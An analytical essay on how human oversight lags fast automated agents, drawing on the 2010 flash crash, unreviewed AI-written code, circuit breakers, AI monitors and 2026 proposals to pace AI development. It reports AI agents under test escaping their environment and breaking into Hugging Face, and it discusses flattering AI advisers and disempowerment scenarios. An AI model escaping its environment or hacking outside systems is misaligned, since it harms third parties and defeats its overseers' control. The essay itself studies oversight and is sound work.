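The flash crash of May 6, 2010 was over before most of the people concerned could respond. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) prints an edited summary.

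At 2:32 in the afternoon, on a day when worries about Greek debt had already unsettled prices, an investment fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the program finished in about twenty minutes. The company had earlier sold the same number of contracts partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

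Trading volume turned out to be a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position only briefly, bought the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if each contract it sold had set off more than eleven trades in the next minute, the program, selling 9 per cent of that volume, would have sold more than one new contract in response, and its sales would have kept growing. In one period of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, while the price fell 1.7 per cent.

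*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the whole fall was 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23 minutes. The exchange had built in the pause beforehand, so nobody had to decide on it that afternoon.

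Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. That rule is prudent for one firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had practically no buyers left. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

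The programs largely did what their owners had set them to do. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, when prices were already rising, because its instructions didn't mention price. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders, which they also do on calm days. A later study, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offers what it calls suggestive evidence for another mechanism. Traders normally keep prices in different markets together by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. When they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different markets had diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first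 to fall.

The lasting harm was small. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events shake people's confidence but probably do little to stop markets from allocating money and risk. Markets also have safeguards that most of society lacks. A single exchange can halt all trading in a contract, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards. That evening, they agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

### How much people can read

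A slower change can also escape notice if there is too much of it to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. By April 2026 it had reached the target, and about nine in ten pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

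| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People who review them (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, roughly 11 went through without any person looking at them. By the end, that figure was about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

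This does not seem to have hurt the company so far. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they add that their measures miss some defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may move more slowly.

If reviewers had kept reading everything at their old pace, a queue would have formed. If 310 pull requests arrive each month and people can read 150, the first month leaves 160 unread, which is more than another month's work, and the queue grows by 160 every month. So the delay d in the equation grows whenever agents produce more than people can read, unless people skim or let some work through unread.

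*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a milder version of the same thing in code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, though this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these developers may be people who were already less likely to wait for reviews. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of code.

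Even careful review would have missed the flash crash, because no single order looked wrong.

An incident in July 2026 suggests how long principals can take to notice what their agents have done. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The escape makes this a case of disobedience, so only the dates matter here. By OpenAI's account, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say the first escape attempt came around 9 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained inaccuracies but did not say which. The company detected the activity eight days after the break-in began, even though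 it was testing those agents. With readings eight days old, proportional correction fails for anything that doubles faster than about every five and a half days.

### Pauses, limits and standing orders

The five-second pause of 2010 was a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops activity automatically when some measure crosses a threshold. It gave programs time to reset rather than giving people time to decide. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after big news. Within months, regulators added five-minute pauses for any large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes.

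Longer halts can backfire. In January 2016 China began to halt its stock market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities scrapped it (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model by four finance researchers that may explain why. In the model, people who want to sell hurry to do so before a halt traps them, which pushes the price towards the threshold. The researchers also found that American futures prices between 2013 and 2020 swung more widely the closer they came to a halt, although a market close to a halt is usually in trouble already, which may account for some of the swings.

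*Circuit breakers and market quality* reaches a different conclusion about the four American halts of March 2020. It finds that traders held back just before each halt, and that afterwards prices were steadier and trading was cheaper. The exchanges' own federation hosts the paper, which covers only four halts. Still, the American threshold is 7 per cent in a calmer market, so both sides may be right about the halts they discuss. The finance researchers themselves advise wider thresholds where prices normally move a lot.

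A circuit breaker also needs a place that all the activity passes through. The Chicago exchange was such a place, while the firms that each paused on their own made matters worse. Landlords' agents that email tenants' agents have no exchange, so somebody would have to create one and require them to use it. A circuit breaker there would stop useful business along with the harmful kind.

*Rate limits* cap how often an agent may act. They are the most direct remedy because they reduce r instead of d. The council with a 44-day loop could in principle correct anything that doubles more slowly than about once a month. But rate limits deprive everybody of the speed they wanted agents for, including a tenant who needs a flat tonight. They are also easy to evade if a principal can run ten agents instead of one. Kirilenko and colleagues oppose limits and fees for fast traders because the traders would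 pass on the cost, and the least sophisticated investors would bear most of it. They prefer short pauses with an orderly reopening.

Principals can also give instructions in advance, as the residents did when they planned for both a dry and a wet summer party. This removes the delay for every case they think of. But an instruction that is sensible for each person can be harmful when thousands of people give it. On 6 May 2010, many small investors had standing orders to sell a share if it fell below a certain price. When prices fell, the orders took effect, and because there were few buyers, the sales pushed prices down further.

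Another remedy is to make results easier to undo. Cancelling trades in 2010 saved many people from absurd losses, but the exchanges cancelled only trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent off, and traders found the process hard to follow. Firms told the regulators that they were less willing to trade when they couldn't tell which trades would stand. Outside markets, results often can't be undone. For example, if a family has already moved out of the city, they won't come back when the council annuls a lease.

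### Whether AI monitors remove the delay

If people are too slow to notice changes, they can use AI systems to monitor them. At the software company, AI now checks more pull requests than people do. An AI monitor that read every new lease in the city would cut the 29 days before the council sees the figures to almost nothing, and if it also enforced the council's rules, a ban would take effect within minutes. With weekly doubling, the council would still wait 15 days on average for its next meeting, but it would have a month left to act.

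If the number of contracts doubles every day, the 6.6 days will often pass before the council meets, so the monitor has to act by itself. It can act at once if the council has told it what to prevent, but the council had never heard of weekly auctions and had no rule about them. The monitor could guess what the council would want, and the guess may well be good. Until the council meets, though, the outcome depends on that guess, and a wrong guess takes as long to correct as any other mistake.

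Speed helps detection as well as spread. If agents make leases spread ten times as fast and monitors detect them ten times as fast, the product of the spread rate r and the delay d stays the same for the part of the loop that monitors run. It is ten times as large for the part that people run, because people are no faster.

Monitors that serve different principals can cause the trouble they are supposed to prevent. The systems that paused trading in May 2010 were monitors, each protecting its own firm. If a thousand investors' monitors see the same alarming figure and most of them run on the same base model, they may well all sell in the same second. A single monitor with power over everyone would avoid this, but much would then depend on who instructs it.

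A more modest arrangement would let the monitor freeze any new kind of lease that spreads faster than a set rate. The freeze would lapse at the council's next meeting unless the council renewed it. The monitor could then delay a lease, but people would still decide whether to allow it. The freeze would delay good leases as well as bad ones for up to a month, and landlords who disliked a competitor's new lease could trigger a freeze by having their own agents sign a few hundred copies.

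## Whether obedient AI systems would help people regain joint control

The council can only freeze new leases if somebody proposes the freeze and enough people agree to it in time. Some critics of the argument about gradual disempowerment think that obedient AI would see to this, and to most of the other problems that separate agents cause each other. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A loyal AI system tells its principal the truth, including where everyone's actions together are leading.
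2. Principals who learn that they are losing control object.
3. They ask their AI systems to help them agree on a remedy.
4. AI makes the agreement feasible.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* applies this reasoning to the people at the top. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people would have to agree. Truthful, superhuman AI assistants would warn these leaders of a coming disaster. The leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, and cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be stable because each player can punish cheating later. The critic finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies could lose their power under these conditions.

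The reasoning holds for the laundry room. Once an assistant had proposed the house rule, the calendar could enforce it for everyone at once, so no household would have to follow it before the others did.

### Whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk

The same critic thinks that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. If AI did all the work, human wages would disappear, but the owners of the machines would collect the income, and by default those owners are people. Loyal AI could invest their money and earn them returns as good as anyone else's. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies would push those wages towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Humans as a whole would stay rich, though a few would probably own most of the wealth. The critic guesses that all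 humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Others who discussed the 2025 paper expect basic honesty and ordinary self-interest to be enough. They assume that AI systems don't lie outright to their makers, that no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it trusts their aims, and that no great war breaks out. Owners and politicians could then see what their systems were doing and change them. They want a plausible step-by-step account of how even the shareholders would end up without money, and they have not found one.

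Kulveit answers that a ministry's AI will serve the ministry, and that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If the government's AI served the president personally instead, a republic would become a dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to resist. One of his co-authors thinks people may knowingly give up power. A rich man, for example, might agree to be powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI do as it pleases. People who refuse such bargains have to compete with people who accept them.

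A defender of the paper also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however good their AI advisers were. This has partly changed. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a listing only helps people who have savings to invest.

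Much of the disagreement is about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. Suppose two companies are equal except that one makes sure its owners can always overrule its AI. If this reduces the company's size by 30 per cent once, it stays at 70 per cent of its rival's size. If the company instead shrinks by 1 per cent relative to its rival every week, it falls to 59 per cent of its rival's size after a year and 7 per cent after five.

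The critics expect human control to put a company at a disadvantage only once, while it aligns its AI. After that, they argue, the AI can pursue growth as hard as a rival's does and still leave the final say to the owners. They also consider it cheap to keep people alive, and one critic puts the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of world output. The paper's defenders expect a continuing disadvantage, because people need hours or weeks for a decision that AI could make in seconds, and each new system needs checking. Nobody has measured which side is right. Developers at the software company let more and more code through unread, which suggests that people skip checks under fairly mild pressure but does not show that firms that kept checking would fall behind.

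Even if the critics are right that gradual disempowerment is only another route to concentrated power, obedient AI systems would not ensure collective control. The outcome the critics forecast comes close to one person owning every AI system.

### Whether people would hear the warning and object

An honest adviser helps only people who choose to have one. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also gives the strongest argument the critic can find against their own view. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, companies stop offering frank answers on subjects that embarrass them, and eventually the companies believe their own products. These systems can still follow instructions. For example, an investor who tells her agent to look after her shares gets good news about them, but an agent that interprets its task narrowly won't mention what all the investors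 together are doing to her town.

The critic is only partly persuaded. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies will also want truthful models for themselves. But the honesty may not carry over to the warnings that matter here, because nobody can check a forecast about who will hold power in twenty years until it is too late to act on it. One of the paper's authors accepts that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to avoid coordination failures, but asks why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers now.

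The warning may not have to come from AI. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect to happen, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term *social singularity* for the upheaval that people's expectation of very advanced AI could cause before such AI exists. On this view, people would object early and loudly.

He also thinks they could split into two camps. People who work for AI companies or their suppliers would defend the industry that pays them, and people who had lost their jobs or their independence to it would fight them. Both camps could understand the trend well and still want opposite things done about it.

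People may also object less to losing control if they remain comfortable. The critic suspects that AI advisers would warn people adequately about death or total loss of power, but perhaps not about a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. The *relative disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people are rich but have little say, is closer to the second case.

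### Knowing about a problem and acting first

Even a well-informed principal who objects may have no reason to be the first to stop. An honest agent for one of the booking service's hundred users could tell her that constant checking gives everyone a payoff of −3.95 instead of 0, but that she would lose another 1 if she stopped alone. She would then tell it to keep checking.

Agents could help more by exchanging conditional pledges. Suppose each user can sign a promise to stop constant checking once a set number of users have signed, and the service enforces the promise. The table shows the results if exactly that number sign and everyone else keeps checking constantly.

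| The pledge takes effect at | Each user who signed | Each user who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 22 signatures | −3.9 | −2.85 |
| 60 signatures | −2 | −0.95 |
| 100 signatures | 0 | nobody is left |

A pledge needs at least 22 signatories before signing leaves them better off. In every row, a signatory who withdrew would cancel the pledge and return herself to −3.95, so nobody who has signed wants to leave. But users who stay out always end up 1.05 ahead of those who sign, so each user hopes that others will fill the quota. A pledge that requires all hundred signatures removes this temptation, but a single user who refuses to sign can then block it.

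A pledge that every party must sign is much more realistic with five parties than with a hundred, which supports the critic's point about the small number of leaders. It is unclear how small that number is. In the case against that view, the critic imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of officials, managers and owners with some say.

The parties would also have to prove that they keep their promises. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting the data and code behind it, and the other country would refuse for fear of giving away secrets. They would have to divide the benefits too, and one of the paper's authors notes that there is usually no clearly correct way to do so. That difficulty would remain even if each agent bargained well for its own principal.

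Repetition helps only if later rounds matter. If a company believes that the first to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently, it has little to fear from later punishment.

Mowshowitz adds that people who cannot coordinate to pause AI development will find it much harder to limit its use. A pause needs the consent of the few who can build the most advanced systems, while limits on use need the consent of every firm and person who could gain an advantage by handing one more decision to AI.

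### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They feared that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

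One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This can be enough for the two technicians with their keys to coordinate, since each wants to act if the other does, but it is not enough for the users of the booking service, who each gain by carrying on whatever the others do.

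In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

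Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, and that he suggested limited exemptions from competition law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. That month OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

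Governments responded modestly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei credits the White House with an accord that advocates similar evaluation across the industry and with a hotline to China for reporting incidents. He published the essay on 30 November with an outline for a federal law that would let regulators block unsafe models and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

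Anthropic also acted alone again. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It began testing a rule that it wait 14 days before using a new model for research on the next model's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News reports that smaller research runs continued and will make up for part of the delay.

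On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI will publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible common yardstick. Altman and Brockman also accept part of the argument that obedience does not guarantee control. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be outside our control if it were far beyond our understanding.

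Some politicians want more than this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and that safety experts called Amodei's plan too weak. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic released two advanced models in November, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that both companies have continued to release such models and say they mean to slow down rather than stop.

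| Proposal | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in each company | Each company alone | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, and evaluators have started at Anthropic |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Each company alone, or a law for all | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 days in the proposed law |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Companies together, with government help | Proposals |
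| Agreement with China on pace | Governments | A hotline for incidents |

### What the case can show about coordination

Commitments are firmest where a company can act alone. Anthropic imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei would require of every company. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition holds Anthropic back, but it may overstate the effect, since the 14 days could also be a first trial of an untested rule.

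It is harder to tell whether the lack of a joint pause is a failure of coordination. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone joined. If he would oppose even a universal pause, its absence reflects what he wants and is not evidence about whether companies can coordinate. Similarly, an observer who saw only the bakers' open shops could not tell whether the bakers had failed to coordinate or preferred to stay open.

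Secrecy has also hindered the first step. Mowshowitz reports that the companies let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. A shared metric such as perplexity reveals fewer company secrets, but it measures what a model can do and gives little indication of how carefully the company handles it.

The case is an imperfect test of the four-step reply. People raised the alarm, so the case does not show whether AI would have done so. One of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down was the break-in at Hugging Face, and obedient agents that gradually reduce people's influence would cause no such incident. The participants were also unusually well placed to coordinate, because they were few, rich and expert, and they publicly agreed about the danger. They still had no joint limit on pace about five months after the staff statement,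 although that is a short time to reach an international agreement or even pass a law.

### When the reply succeeds

Obedient AI would help people regain joint control if the following conditions held:

- People's AI advisers raise collective problems even when nobody asks, and people believe them about things they can't check yet.
- The people who would lose control still have something that the others need, such as work, votes or money, when they find out.
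- The parties are so few that a pledge can require all of them, or a law binds those who would rather leave it to others.
- Each party can check that the others comply without giving away its own secrets.
- They can agree on who bears the cost.
- All this happens before anyone who breaks the agreement can gain a permanent advantage.

The laundry room meets these conditions easily. The leading AI companies come close to meeting the third and are trying to meet the fourth by using outside evaluators, but they have little time if the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently. Thousands of flat-hunters or millions of investors cannot all sign one pledge, so they need a law. Loyal agents could draft it, explain it and check that people follow it, but it will pass only if the legislature still answers to the people.
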